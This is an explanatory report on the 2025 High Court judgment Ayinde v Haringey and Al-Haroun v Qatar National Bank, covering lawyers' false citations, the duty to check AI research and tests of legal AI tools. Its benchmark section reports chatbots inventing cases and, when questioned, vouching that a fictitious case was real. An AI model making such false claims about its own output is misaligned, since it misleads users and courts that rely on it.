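# Dame Victoria Sharp on generative AI in legal research and the duties of lawyers

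## What the court said about AI and legal research, and whether tests bear it out

*Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) is a judgment of the High Court of England and Wales about lawyers who put false citations before the courts and generative AI's role in producing them. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text or other content from a prompt. Dame Victoria Sharp, then President of the King's Bench Division, gave the judgment on 6 June 2025 for herself and Mr Justice Johnson. The division is the largest of the High Court's three, and its President is one of the country's most senior judges. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg reported in *Intelligence v Independence* in June 2026 that Sharp would retire that summer.

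The two judges sat as a Divisional Court, a sitting of the High Court with two or more judges. They were using the Hamid jurisdiction (named after a 2012 case), the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties lawyers owe it. Two matters had reached them by this route: Ayinde v Haringey, in which a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist, and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank, in which a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research.

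### The statement and the duty

The court's reasoning on AI takes up five short paragraphs, numbered 4 to 8. The court first said that AI can be useful in litigation and that lawyers already use it to manage large disclosure exercises, in which each side sifts its documents for those it must show the other. It expected AI to keep an important role. In paragraph 5, it added the condition that people must oversee the use of AI, within rules that hold lawyers to their existing professional standards.

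In paragraph 6, the court said that freely available generative AI tools "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research", the sentence that made the judgment well known. The court listed four ways their output can fail: a coherent and plausible answer may be entirely incorrect, and the tools may make confident assertions that are untrue, cite sources that do not exist, or quote passages that do not appear in the genuine source they name. A lawyer can discover that a case is missing by searching for its name in a database, but catching an invented quotation takes more work, because the lawyer has to open the real judgment and look for the words.

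In paragraph 7, the court said that lawyers who use AI for research have a duty to check the accuracy of that research against authoritative sources before using it to advise a client or argue in court. It named the government's legislation database, the National Archives database of judgments, the official Law Reports, and the databases of reputable legal publishers. In paragraph 8, it said the same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, which it compared to relying on a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister, or on an internet search.

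The court found only "freely available" tools unreliable, but the duty to check applies to anyone who uses "artificial intelligence" for research, including a lawyer with an expensive subscription. Evidence on paid tools therefore helps show how useful that duty is.

### How false output arises

In a footnote, the court attributed the problem to the design of large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. These models generate text by predicting which words come next, using patterns from a vast amount of training data. That process doesn't involve looking anything up. A legal citation has a very regular form (two names, a year, an abbreviation for the court, a number), so a model can produce a well-formed one whether or not the case exists.

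Linklaters' *Allens AI Australian law benchmark* gives an example of the pattern-matching. Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, answered a question on Australian law with a fictitious case that closely resembled a real English one, Navitaire v easyJet. The fictitious case had an Australian court's abbreviation instead of the English court's, and Jetstar, an Australian budget airline, instead of easyJet.

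Many newer tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database or the web and gives the model the passages it finds, and the model writes an answer from them. This should reduce outright invention because the model has real documents to draw on, but the search can still miss the controlling case, and the model can misread the right case or cite it for a point it does not decide.

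Giving models search does not fully prevent fabrication either. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study not specific to law, eight models with search fabricated 4.8% of the web links they gave. The rate was 10.7% across two "deep research" agents, which run many searches before writing a long report. One agent's rate was 3.5% and the other's was 13.3%, so how a product is built matters a good deal.

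Real sources that do not support the claim can be a much larger problem than invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim. Checking only that each provision existed would have missed about 97% of the bad citations.

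### Why the check has to come from outside the tool

The court's appendix describes Mata v Avianca, a 2023 New York case. A lawyer had filed material from ChatGPT, and neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge could find seven of the cases it cited. The judge ordered the lawyer to produce them. The lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases instead of looking for them, and gave the summaries to the court. The judge called their legal analysis "gibberish".

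English law librarians ran a small version of the same experiment in early 2025. According to Counsel's *Hallucinated case citations*, they had come across a non-existent case during a real enquiry and asked several free and paid chatbots about it. In Inner Temple Library's *Question-and-response experiment* (2025), the free version of ChatGPT summarised "Johnson v Smith & Co [2015] EWCA Civ 1230" as a dispute over misrepresentation in a property sale. Meta AI described a case about a dishonest solicitor, while Copilot, Perplexity and both the free and paid versions of Gemini described cases about undisclosed commissions. Only Claude and the paid version of ChatGPT gave no summary.

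When the librarians followed up by asking for its source, free ChatGPT withdrew its summary but described the case as "an actual case" on a different subject. It described the case as not real only when they asked outright whether it was made up. Perplexity's answer to the same question was that the case was not made up. One invented case tested on one occasion is too little to rank the products, but it shows that a tool's assurance about its own citation is very weak evidence that the case exists.

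Sharp gave a reason for this in a lecture later that year, *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process* (Sharp, 2025). She explained that asking a generative AI tool to justify an answer starts a new computation, which generates more text and may have no connection with the one that produced the answer.

Careful prompting is the obvious alternative, and a tax tribunal had recommended it shortly before. In Zzaman v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (2025), a litigant in person (someone conducting a case without a lawyer) had used AI to help write his arguments, and the cases he cited were genuine but did not support them. The tribunal thought users could reduce the danger by writing clear prompts, asking for specific paragraphs of each authority, checking that the tool had live internet access, telling it not to answer if unsure, and asking it for the weaknesses of their case.

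Sharp's court agreed about the danger but did not accept that the last two of these steps materially reduced it. The High Court said that "the critical safeguard is to check any output by reference to an authoritative source." It did not specifically criticise the other suggestions, and asking for paragraph numbers at least makes that check quicker.

A separate AI system with access to case databases could help a lawyer decide which citations to check first, but it could not yet replace the lawyer's own check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested such systems on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from American appeal briefs into which they had inserted errors. The best system, which used GPT-5 with legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the false citations but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its overall score implies that more of its alarms were false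 than true.

### What the tests show

Early evidence came from tests of paid products. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, a hallucination being plausible but false output from a language model. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported a Stanford study that tested such claims, using a method the researchers had preregistered, or fixed in advance. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison, hallucinated more often. The published version (Magesh, 2025) reported accuracy rates of 65% for Lexis+ AI and 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. These products date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about what the same companies sell now.

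In a 2025 test of legal research, AI products outscored lawyers. The evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions on American law to three specialist legal products, the paid Team version of ChatGPT with web search, and practising lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers blind, giving half the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the sources and 10% to presentation. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave overall scores of between 74% and 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy alone, Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) gave averages of 80% for the AI tools and 71% for the lawyers. The specialist products' clearest advantage over ChatGPT was a six-point lead on the quality of their sources.

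Several things weaken this result somewhat. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were all absent and that any vendor could withdraw before publication. Vals AI also had a customer relationship with at least one participant. The lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which could lose them marks for omissions, and they still did better on four of the ten question types. Even so, the result makes it hard to read the court's sentence as a claim that AI is worse at research than a lawyer. That was probably no longer true of a good chatbot with web search, on American law, by July 2025, when Vals AI collected the answers.

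LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a controlled trial with 127 law students. Those who used a legal tool with retrieval produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Those who used o1-preview, an OpenAI model, without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

The most demanding recent test is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions on American law, each with a list of elements that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. The researchers gave 13 models tools for searching the web and case law. An answer passed only if it contained every element and its cited sources were valid and matched the authorities claimed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, although it earned 85.4% of the available marks when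 the researchers allowed partial credit. Most answers were nearly right but lacked something a lawyer would need. In 4.3% of runs across all the models, the answer contained every required element and failed only because of its sources.

Without search tools, the same model passed on 8.7%. Chen and Yin (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, also found that models performed very poorly from memory. On the tasks that relied most on recalling American authorities, 20 of the 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. The court's description of a tool that predicts words and looks nothing up fits these results closely, but it fits a chatbot with search less well.

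Scores have kept rising. On the live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), dated 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had dropped to 25th place with a score close to its earlier one. The top system still gave an incomplete or badly sourced answer to more than four questions in ten. The pass mark is strict, and these percentages are not comparable with the 69% that lawyers scored under a scheme that gave partial credit.

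None of these tests covered the free tools the court was writing about. Liu and colleagues came closest. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The rate rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference, so these rates exclude real cases cited for the wrong point.

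English law has had much less attention. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026) notes a considerable lack of public benchmarks for legal AI in the United Kingdom. The law firm Linklaters has tested models on 50 hard questions of the kind that would need a specialist lawyer two years into practice. Senior lawyers marked the answers. In Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, published in February 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 out of 10 and Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0, compared with 4.4 for the best model of October 2023. Linklaters advised against using either of the newer models for English legal advice without expert supervision, but said they could be useful for a first draft or a cross-check.

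The consumer organisation Which? tested six widely used AI tools in September 2025 from a British location, using 40 everyday questions, some of them legal. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder after bad work. Which? warned that this could put the customer in breach of contract. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* adds that the tools often missed differences in the rules between parts of the United Kingdom, particularly on legal questions. That is a serious fault for anyone researching English law, but the test used consumer questions and did not ask for case citations. None of these studies measured how often a free chatbot of late 2026 would invent an English case.

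### Error rates and reliance

A tool that is right nearly all the time can still be unsafe to use unchecked, because a legal document contains many citations and a single false one can mislead the court. If each citation independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 45 citations in a document are sound is 0.99^45, or about 64%. That leaves about a 36% chance that at least one is false.

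At the 1.23% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for the best GPT-4o release, a typical document would have a 43% chance of containing at least one false citation. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance would be 95%, and a typical document would contain about three false citations. The error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 4,500 to bring the chance below 1%.

Real errors probably cluster in obscure areas of law rather than occurring independently. If so, fewer documents would contain a false citation, but the affected ones would contain more. The percentages would change, but an unchecked document would still be unreliable.

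The court's sentence seems best read as a warning against relying on AI output unchecked, which holds for every tool in these tests, paid or free. If it meant that AI cannot do useful legal research, it was already doubtful for the better tools in 2025 and is wrong now. The lawyers' own score of 69% does not weaken the warning, since the court compared AI with a trainee, whose work a responsible lawyer also checks. But AI also makes a different kind of error. Fabricated citations were rare before language models, as Liu and colleagues observe, so lawyers' older checking habits did not have to allow for them.

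### Sharp's later lectures, and a more optimistic view

Sharp returned to the subject twice. In the Mayflower Lecture, in Plymouth in late 2025, she described generative AI as designed to produce coherent text "rather than the 'right' answer". She was more worried about its opacity, arguing that a false citation can at least be spotted, but nobody can trace how a model reached a given result. She still accepted AI as a "jolly useful" servant of the courts, borrowing a colleague's phrase.

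Sharp gave a fuller account of the technology in her Inner Temple lecture of 22 June 2026, *Without Fear or Favour* (Sharp, 2026). She said that retrieval tools and further training may shape a model's output, but that the output could still be fluent and false: "Fluency is not truth and coherence is not judgment." She also warned of automation bias, the human tendency to defer to systems that appear technical and neutral. This tendency is a reason to doubt that lawyers will check more carefully as the tools improve. Yet she thought that, with the courts under such strain, it would be "irresponsible not to use AI" for work such as listing, transcription and translation.

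One reader of Rozenberg's newsletter replied that Sharp was judging AI by its present generation. The reader argued that most of the flaws she named are engineering problems, and that the greater long-term risk is that judges will fail to use a technology that can expose human error. The rise in Legal Research Bench scores supports this view, but false citations increased between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which suggests that newer models will not automatically produce fewer of them. The duty in paragraph 7 depends only on the flaws being common enough to matter today, even if they are later fixed.

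Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed the civil justice system as Master of the Rolls, predicted in a speech on 5 May that lawyers and judges would use AI in every aspect of their work, and that it would deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Sharp did not dispute the gain in speed, but she was concerned that courts might come to choose and assess AI tools mainly by how much time they save.

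## Ayinde v Haringey: five cases that did not exist

Frederick Ayinde had to leave his home of five years in north London in May 2023, and the next month he applied to the London Borough of Haringey as a homeless person. He had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, but the council decided that he was not in "priority need" of housing. According to Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Ayinde's GP then told the council that homelessness increased the risk to him tenfold. He slept on park benches and other people's sofas, and in July 2024 he had a heart attack. On 1 August a county court judge quashed the council's decision. Ayinde then asked for temporary accommodation. When the council gave no proper response, his lawyers applied for judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully.

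Ayinde's lawyers were the Haringey Law Centre, a charity, and Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister (someone in the last, supervised stage of training for the Bar). Forey wrote and signed the grounds for judicial review, dated 28 August 2024. The grounds misstated the law and cited five cases that did not exist.

### The grounds

The misstatement concerned section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996, under which a council "may" secure accommodation for people while they wait for it to review a decision on their homelessness. Forey wrote that the section "requires" the council to do so. If the council had a duty, Ayinde would only have had to show that it had not housed him. Because the council has a discretion, he had to show that it had used that discretion wrongly, for example by ignoring his medical evidence.

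To support the supposed duty, Forey cited El Gendi v Camden [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). According to the grounds, the High Court had held in that case that failing to provide interim accommodation was a breach of statutory duty and caused unnecessary hardship to vulnerable people. No case of that name exists. Sharp and Johnson (2025), in *Ayinde v Haringey, Al-Haroun v Qatar*, explained that the number belongs to a dispute between a charity and Greater Manchester Magistrates' Court about business rates. Anyone who looked up the number would have found a genuine High Court judgment from the right year, and would have had to read its title to see that something was wrong.

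The other four false cases also had ordinary names. Each was supposedly brought against a London borough (Waltham Forest, Ealing, Barnet and Lambeth), and Forey attributed the Lambeth case to the Court of Appeal, whose decisions bind the High Court.

### The council's letters and the reply

In October 2024 a deputy judge gave Ayinde permission to bring his claim and ordered the council to house him until it was decided. Nobody questioned the citations until 4 February 2025, when the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find five of the cases. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre, and Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal he supervised, both asked Forey for copies that day, and Hussain asked again by phone the next day. On 18 February the council's solicitor wrote again. He went through the cases one by one, told the law centre that they did not exist and threatened to apply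 for costs.

Forey produced no copies. On 4 March she sent Hussain a draft reply, said she was still learning, and asked whether Hussain or Amadigwe could review it. Amadigwe's only instruction was to change "me" and "I" to "we". In the reply, sent on 5 March, the law centre offered "our deepest apologies" but called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" that the lawyers could correct before the hearing in April, and denied any obligation to explain them. It also suggested that the council was raising the errors to avoid "really serious legal research". Two days later the council applied for a wasted costs order.

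### Ritchie J's findings

Mr Justice Ritchie heard the application on 3 April. By then the council had housed Ayinde and the two sides had settled the main claim. Forey told the judge that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list of cases with the principle each had decided. She said she had "dragged and dropped" El Gendi from the list into the grounds. Ritchie rejected this explanation because she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist. Forey twice called the false cases "minor citation errors".

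The council's barrister suggested that Forey had used AI. Ritchie would not make a finding either way, because she had not given sworn evidence or been cross-examined. He did find that she had included the cases intentionally, "not caring whether they existed or not".

A wasted costs order makes a lawyer personally pay costs caused by their own conduct. Before making one, the court must be satisfied that the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this led someone to incur unnecessary costs, and that an order is just in all the circumstances. It must also give the lawyer a reasonable opportunity to respond. Ritchie first said that the conduct was all three, then that he was sure only that it was improper and unreasonable, because negligence depended on whether Forey had taken the text from AI without checking it. The result was the same, since any one of the three is enough.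 The council had spent money pursuing the missing cases, and Ritchie thought it had been right to do so.

It was less clear whether an order would be just, because the council had failed to file a defence despite being expressly ordered to. Ritchie barred it from defending the main claim. He decided that the council's failings did not outweigh the lawyers' "appalling professional misbehaviour", and ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

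Earlier the same day, Ritchie had ordered the council to pay £13,500 towards the costs of the claim. Because of the false citations, he also cut this by £7,000, taking £2,000 from Forey's fees and £5,000 from the law centre's. With the wasted costs, the false citations cost Ayinde's side £11,000 of the £13,500.

Ritchie found the episode hard to understand because some of the arguments were strong. The invented Waltham Forest case was cited to support a submission that the council had ignored Ayinde's medical evidence, and the judge considered that submission reasonable and fair in law. "Why put a fake case in?" he asked. He had a transcript sent to the Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), and in May he referred the matter to the judge in charge of Hamid cases. It reached Sharp and Johnson on 23 May.

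### The duties at stake and the court's powers

Four of the ten core duties in the BSB's code of conduct mattered here. Barristers must observe their duty to the court in the administration of justice, act with honesty and integrity, avoid behaviour likely to reduce public trust in the profession, and provide a competent standard of work. More detailed rules forbid them to mislead the court "knowingly or recklessly", or to draft a document containing a contention they do not consider properly arguable. Ritchie found that Forey did not care whether the cases existed, which is close to a description of recklessness, so a breach would not depend on proof that she knew they were false.

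The BSB also publishes a statement of what every barrister must be able to do from the first day of practice, including drafting accurate court documents, citing authorities properly and recognising the limits of their competence.

When a lawyer fails in these duties, the court can choose from several responses, which Sharp and Johnson set out.

| Response | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Public admonishment | Unlikely to be enough by itself, save in exceptional circumstances |
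| Costs or wasted costs order | Any lawyer who offers false material as genuine risks a wasted costs order |
| Striking out the case | Available where the facts justify it |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate for false citations, whether or not AI produced them |
| Contempt proceedings | Where the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true; up to two years in prison |
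| Referral to the police | Only for the most egregious cases of deliberate deception, which can amount to perverting the course of justice; up to life imprisonment |

The choice depends on the facts, and the court listed seven likely factors: the importance of setting and enforcing standards, how the false material came to be there, whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, any steps to limit the damage, the time and money that others lost, the effect on the underlying case, and the general aim of dealing with cases justly and at proportionate cost. Forey and the law centre did badly on the third factor, the explanation. The council had pointed out the problem two months before the hearing, and a frank answer in February would probably have avoided most of the costs that followed.

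Police referral is a real possibility. The judges mentioned a barrister who served a 12-month prison sentence for deliberately causing another person to put a fake authority before a court. The BSB decided to disbar him in 2008, long before generative AI.

### The contempt test

Contempt of court is deliberate interference with the administration of justice. The court first asks whether a contempt may have been committed. If that threshold is met, the court decides whether to start proceedings, which is a matter of judgement. If it starts them, the contempt must still be proved to the criminal standard.

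Negligence, however serious, does not meet the test. A lawyer who carelessly cites a false case, believing it to be real, has misled the court without trying to deceive it. The test can be hard to meet. In Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet, decided in January 2025, litigants in person had relied on a summary of a non-existent Court of Appeal case. Mr Justice Kerr decided "somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings because he thought it unlikely that a judge could be sure they had known it was fake.

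Forey accepted before the Divisional Court that she had been negligent and, during the hearing, that she had acted unreasonably. She denied acting improperly or intending to mislead anyone. In a witness statement she certified as true, she also denied using AI tools for legal research. No court has found that she used them.

Sharp and Johnson nevertheless held that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings. In their view, either she had deliberately included fake citations, which was a clear contempt, or she had used generative AI to produce her list of cases or parts of the grounds and untruthfully denied it, which was also a contempt. The judges noticed some signs of AI in the grounds, including a "somewhat formulaic" style and the spelling "emphasized", where Forey's correspondence used "emphasised". These are weak clues, since people also write formulaic prose and some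 British publishers prefer the -ize ending.

A third possibility is that Forey searched the web and took the cases from a summary above the results without realising that AI had generated it. She would then not have faked the citations deliberately, and her denial would have been mistaken but honest. In a second witness statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she wrote that she might have searched on "Google or Safari" and taken account of such summaries. The court said that it had no evidence that the five cases had come from them, and that her barrister had not directly argued that they had.

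The idea is not far-fetched. *AI & access to justice*, an article by Carter and Kher, two of the law centre's solicitors, points out that many public search tools now have generative AI built in. Forey's solicitors searched the internet and found the false citations only in Ritchie's judgment and reports of it. An ordinary web page is therefore an unlikely source, but a search summary remains possible, because software can generate one afresh for each query and it may leave no trace. The explanation requires a good deal of bad luck, though. Forey would have had to pick up five invented cases, each with an invented decision, without once opening a judgment, and then miss the problem during a month of requests for copies.

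The threshold was probably still met, because the court had to decide only that a contempt may have been committed and did not have to exclude every innocent explanation. Ritchie's finding also suggests an argument for contempt that does not depend on AI, because someone who does not care whether a case exists arguably has no honest belief that it does. Sharp and Johnson did not rely on that argument, and a court trying the contempt would have had to decide how much weight to give Ritchie's finding.

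### Why the court did not start contempt proceedings

The judges gave five reasons for stopping at the threshold:

1. Contempt proceedings are summary, and some of the factual disputes would have been hard to resolve in them.
2. There were questions about the people who had trained and supervised Forey, signed off her pupillage, given her work and marketed her services, and proceedings against her alone could not answer them.
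3. Ritchie had already criticised her in public and referred her to the BSB, which would investigate.
4. She was extremely junior, apparently working beyond her competence, and in difficult circumstances at home and at work.
5. The court's main concern was that lawyers should understand the consequences of using AI for research without checking the results.

The second reason seems the strongest, because a trial for contempt would have put all the blame on the most junior person involved. The fifth is less persuasive, since a prosecution would have made the consequences at least as clear. The court seems to have recognised that other lawyers might take comfort from its leniency. It said the decision was "not a precedent" and that those who failed in their obligations risked "severe sanction".

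Forey qualified as a barrister in 2021, started pupillage in September 2023, and was still a pupil when she appeared before Ritchie. She said that she had received little formal supervision in her first six months and none in the next six, when she had a very busy practice and nobody checked her written work. Under the Bar's training rules, supervisors must have suitable training, chambers must document a pupil's progress, and nobody should sign off a pupil who has not reached the required standard. The court invited Forey's chambers to attend the hearing. Afterwards the chambers' director sent an email disputing that her supervision had been inadequate. The judges passed it to the other lawyers but did not seek further evidence, so neither account has been tested.

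Two other facts made matters worse for Forey. On 10 April 2025, a week after the hearing before Ritchie, a barrister standing in for her told a county court judge that documents Forey had written in another case, also for the law centre, cited several cases that did not exist. That judge accepted assurances from Forey and her head of chambers and did not refer her to the BSB. On 22 April, according to Forey, a senior member of chambers advised her to delete her list of cases and use a recognised legal search engine instead. She did so. Deleting the list removed what was probably the best evidence of where the false cases had come from.

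### The solicitor and the paralegal

Ritchie had strongly criticised the reply of 5 March, which went out in Hussain's name. Ayinde later waived legal professional privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential, and the internal emails showed that Forey had written the reply. Sharp and Johnson found Hussain "not at fault in any way". She had passed everything to Amadigwe or Forey and done as they told her. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025), a statement from the law centre's solicitors, adds that the first judgment had referred to her as a solicitor.

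Forey said that she had told Hussain on 4 March that she could not find the case reports. Hussain denied it, and the dispute remains open.

Amadigwe said that the law centre relied heavily on specialist barristers and did not usually check their citations. It had not occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist, and after reading Forey's draft he thought there were only minor errors. The court accepted that he had not deliberately misled anyone and that the law centre was an overstretched charity. But it noted that legal aid had paid for both the solicitors and the barrister in this case. The council's letters had been clear, and his response was inadequate. He has since told his staff to check every citation from barristers.

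### The "mislabelled tin"

Forey's main defence was that the legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. She said these were the cases she had "intended" to cite, which the court found not credible if she meant it literally. Her side compared the false citations to the wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. The judges thought this comparison "entirely misses the point and shows a worrying lack of insight".

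The defence has some force for part of the grounds. Ritchie thought the submission about medical evidence was good without its false case, and Ayinde got his accommodation. But the defence fails for El Gendi. Forey said she had meant R (Kelly) v Birmingham, a genuine decision from 2009, but she admitted that it concerned section 188(1), under which councils do have a duty, and not section 188(3), so her legal point was wrong as well as her citation.

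The comparison would be poor even if every principle had been correct. A barrister who cites a case is telling the judge that another court has considered the point and decided it in a particular way. That gives the argument weight that the barrister's own opinion lacks, and the weight is unjustified if the case does not exist.

Mr Justice Fordham had rejected a similar argument ten days before the Divisional Court's hearing. In *Venkateshwarlu Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (Fordham, 2025), a former solicitor was appealing, more than seven years late, against a 2017 decision to strike him off. Bandla cited 53 real cases and 25 that did not exist. Legal Futures' *Ex-solicitor cited fake cases in bid to appeal strike-off* reports that he denied using AI to draft his grounds of appeal and said he had just used Google and not checked the results. When Fordham asked why he should not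 strike out the grounds, Bandla answered that the points were sound even if the cases were not real. Fordham was "wholly unpersuaded" and struck the grounds out as an abuse of the court's process.

Striking out was easier to justify in Bandla's case than it would have been in Ayinde's. Bandla had chosen the citations himself and kept them in after the SRA challenged them, and Fordham refused him an extension of time in any event. Striking out Ayinde's claim would have punished a seriously ill man for his barrister's mistakes, whereas costs orders and referrals fell on the lawyers.

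### The referrals to the regulators

Ritchie had already referred Forey to the BSB, and Forey had reported herself, but Sharp and Johnson referred her again. They asked the BSB to consider how the false cases were put before two courts, whether her accounts were truthful, how her list was deleted and whether anyone could recover it, and whether those responsible for her pupillage had followed the rules. They asked the SRA to look at how Amadigwe had responded to the council's letters and what he had done to satisfy himself that Forey was competent to do the work.

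Neither regulator appears to have published an outcome for Forey or Amadigwe by early December 2026, eighteen months after the judgment. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026), which hears the more serious cases against solicitors, described a different case as its first over a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings, so it had not already ruled on AI use in Ayinde. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reported in September that the lawyer in that case had used misleading AI-generated citations while defending himself before the tribunal, which struck him off. The SRA can settle less serious matters without going to the tribunal, and complaints against barristers go through a separate system.

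## Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank: a solicitor who relied on his client's research

The second case before Sharp and Johnson involved much more money and many more false citations. Hamad Al-Haroun, a Kuwaiti citizen living in Britain, was suing Qatar National Bank and QNB Capital for £89.4 million over alleged breaches of a financing agreement. His solicitor was Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors, not Sunnelah Hussain, the paralegal in Ayinde's case.

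*Hamad Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank QPSC & Anor* (Foxton, 2025) describes a dispute that began with a failed purchase of shares in a Jordanian bank. Al-Haroun said that Qatar National Bank had agreed to finance the purchase. When the sale fell through, a company linked to him brought an arbitration against the seller in Switzerland and lost. He complained that the bank had given the seller a false letter to use as evidence in the arbitration.

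### An application about a deadline

The false citations appeared in a minor procedural argument. The defendants had applied to challenge the English court's jurisdiction and to end the claim without a trial. In April 2025 Mrs Justice Dias gave them more time to file their evidence. Al-Haroun applied to set that extension aside, relying on his own witness statement and one from Hussain. Both sides agreed the judge could decide the application without a hearing, so no advocate had to take her through the cases.

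Dias dismissed the application on 9 May and referred the papers to the judge in charge of Hamid cases. A judicial assistant had listed 45 citations from the witness statements and from letters to the court. Eighteen of the cited cases did not exist. Many of the other 27 did not contain the words quoted from them, did not support the point they were cited for, and had nothing to do with the subject of the application.

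Sharp and Johnson did not give a figure for each of these faults. The assistant's summary was that "the vast majority of the authorities are made up or misunderstood", which implies that many of the citations of real cases were faulty too. A lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have removed 18 citations and kept the rest.

One of the invented cases was a decision attributed to Dias herself. She wrote that, on the face of it, such citations could only result from a conscious attempt to mislead or "an unacceptable failure to exercise reasonable diligence".

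On 12 May, Sharp (2025), in *Order by the Rt Hon. Dame Victoria Sharp*, listed both cases for a hearing eleven days later. In Al-Haroun's case she called on Hussain, his firm, and anyone else who had drafted or reviewed the documents on the client's behalf. She invited them to consider taking legal advice first, because the court was obliged to consider contempt proceedings.

### Who did what

Al-Haroun took responsibility for the false material in his own statement. He said he had generated the citations using publicly available AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had been completely confident that they were genuine. He apologised to the court, the defendants and his lawyers, and tried to clear his solicitor of blame. Foxton later concluded that Al-Haroun's use of AI was the source of all the hallucinated references, including those in Hussain's statement.

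Hussain admitted relying on his client's research without checking it. He reported himself to the SRA, withdrew from all litigation work, and promised to review his practices and take further training. His barrister, David Lonsdale, told the court that the conduct "could not be worse" and that relying on a lay client's research was the last thing a solicitor should do.

A second barrister had seen the documents before they reached the court. Lonsdale said in mitigation that the barrister advised against making the application but did not point out that the citations were fake. This mitigation is weak, because Hussain would have avoided the episode by taking the advice.

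### The duty to check other people's research

In paragraph 8, Sharp and Johnson extended the duty to check to other people's AI research, which they compared with a trainee's work or an internet search. They did not explain the comparison at length, but the reasons are easy to see. A trainee has some legal education and can answer questions about the work, yet the lawyer in charge is still responsible for it. A search result comes with no such assurance, so the lawyer has even less reason to trust it. Either way, the judge deals only with the lawyer who presents the material and has to be able to rely on that lawyer. Al-Haroun could answer questions about his research, but he had no legal training and had a great deal of money at stake. Sharp and Johnson thought it "extraordinary" that the lawyer was relying on the client for legal research "rather than the other way around".

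Paragraph 8 covers only research done with AI, and the judges did not say whether Hussain knew how his client had found the cases. This probably makes no difference, because later in the judgment they stated a wider rule that a lawyer may not rely on a lay client for the accuracy of citations or quotations in documents the lawyer puts before the court. The wider rule is also more practical, since a solicitor often cannot tell which cases on a client's list came from a chatbot.

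The position is less clear when a solicitor relies on a barrister. Paragraph 8 seems to apply if the barrister used AI. But when the court referred Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in Ayinde's case, to the SRA, it did not list his original failure to check Sarah Forey's citations among the matters to consider. A solicitor who instructs a competent specialist may therefore have somewhat more room to trust the work, at least until someone questions it.

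According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations*, a tribunal judge named Lindsley later ruled that a solicitor who delegates work to another fee-earner remains responsible for its accuracy.

### The solicitors' rules

Sharp and Johnson described the rules for solicitors as materially similar to those for barristers. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) quotes the rules most relevant to Hussain.

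| Rule | What a solicitor must do | How it bears on Hussain's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Not mislead the court, or allow others, including the client, to do so | He put his client's false citations before a judge |
| 2.4 | Make only properly arguable submissions | Many of the citations gave his submissions no real support |
| 2.6 | Not waste the court's time | Court staff had to check the citations, and the case then needed a disciplinary hearing |
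| 3.2 | Provide a competent service | He did not check the legal research |
| 3.5 | Remain accountable for legal work done through people he supervises or manages | This fits a trainee better than a client |

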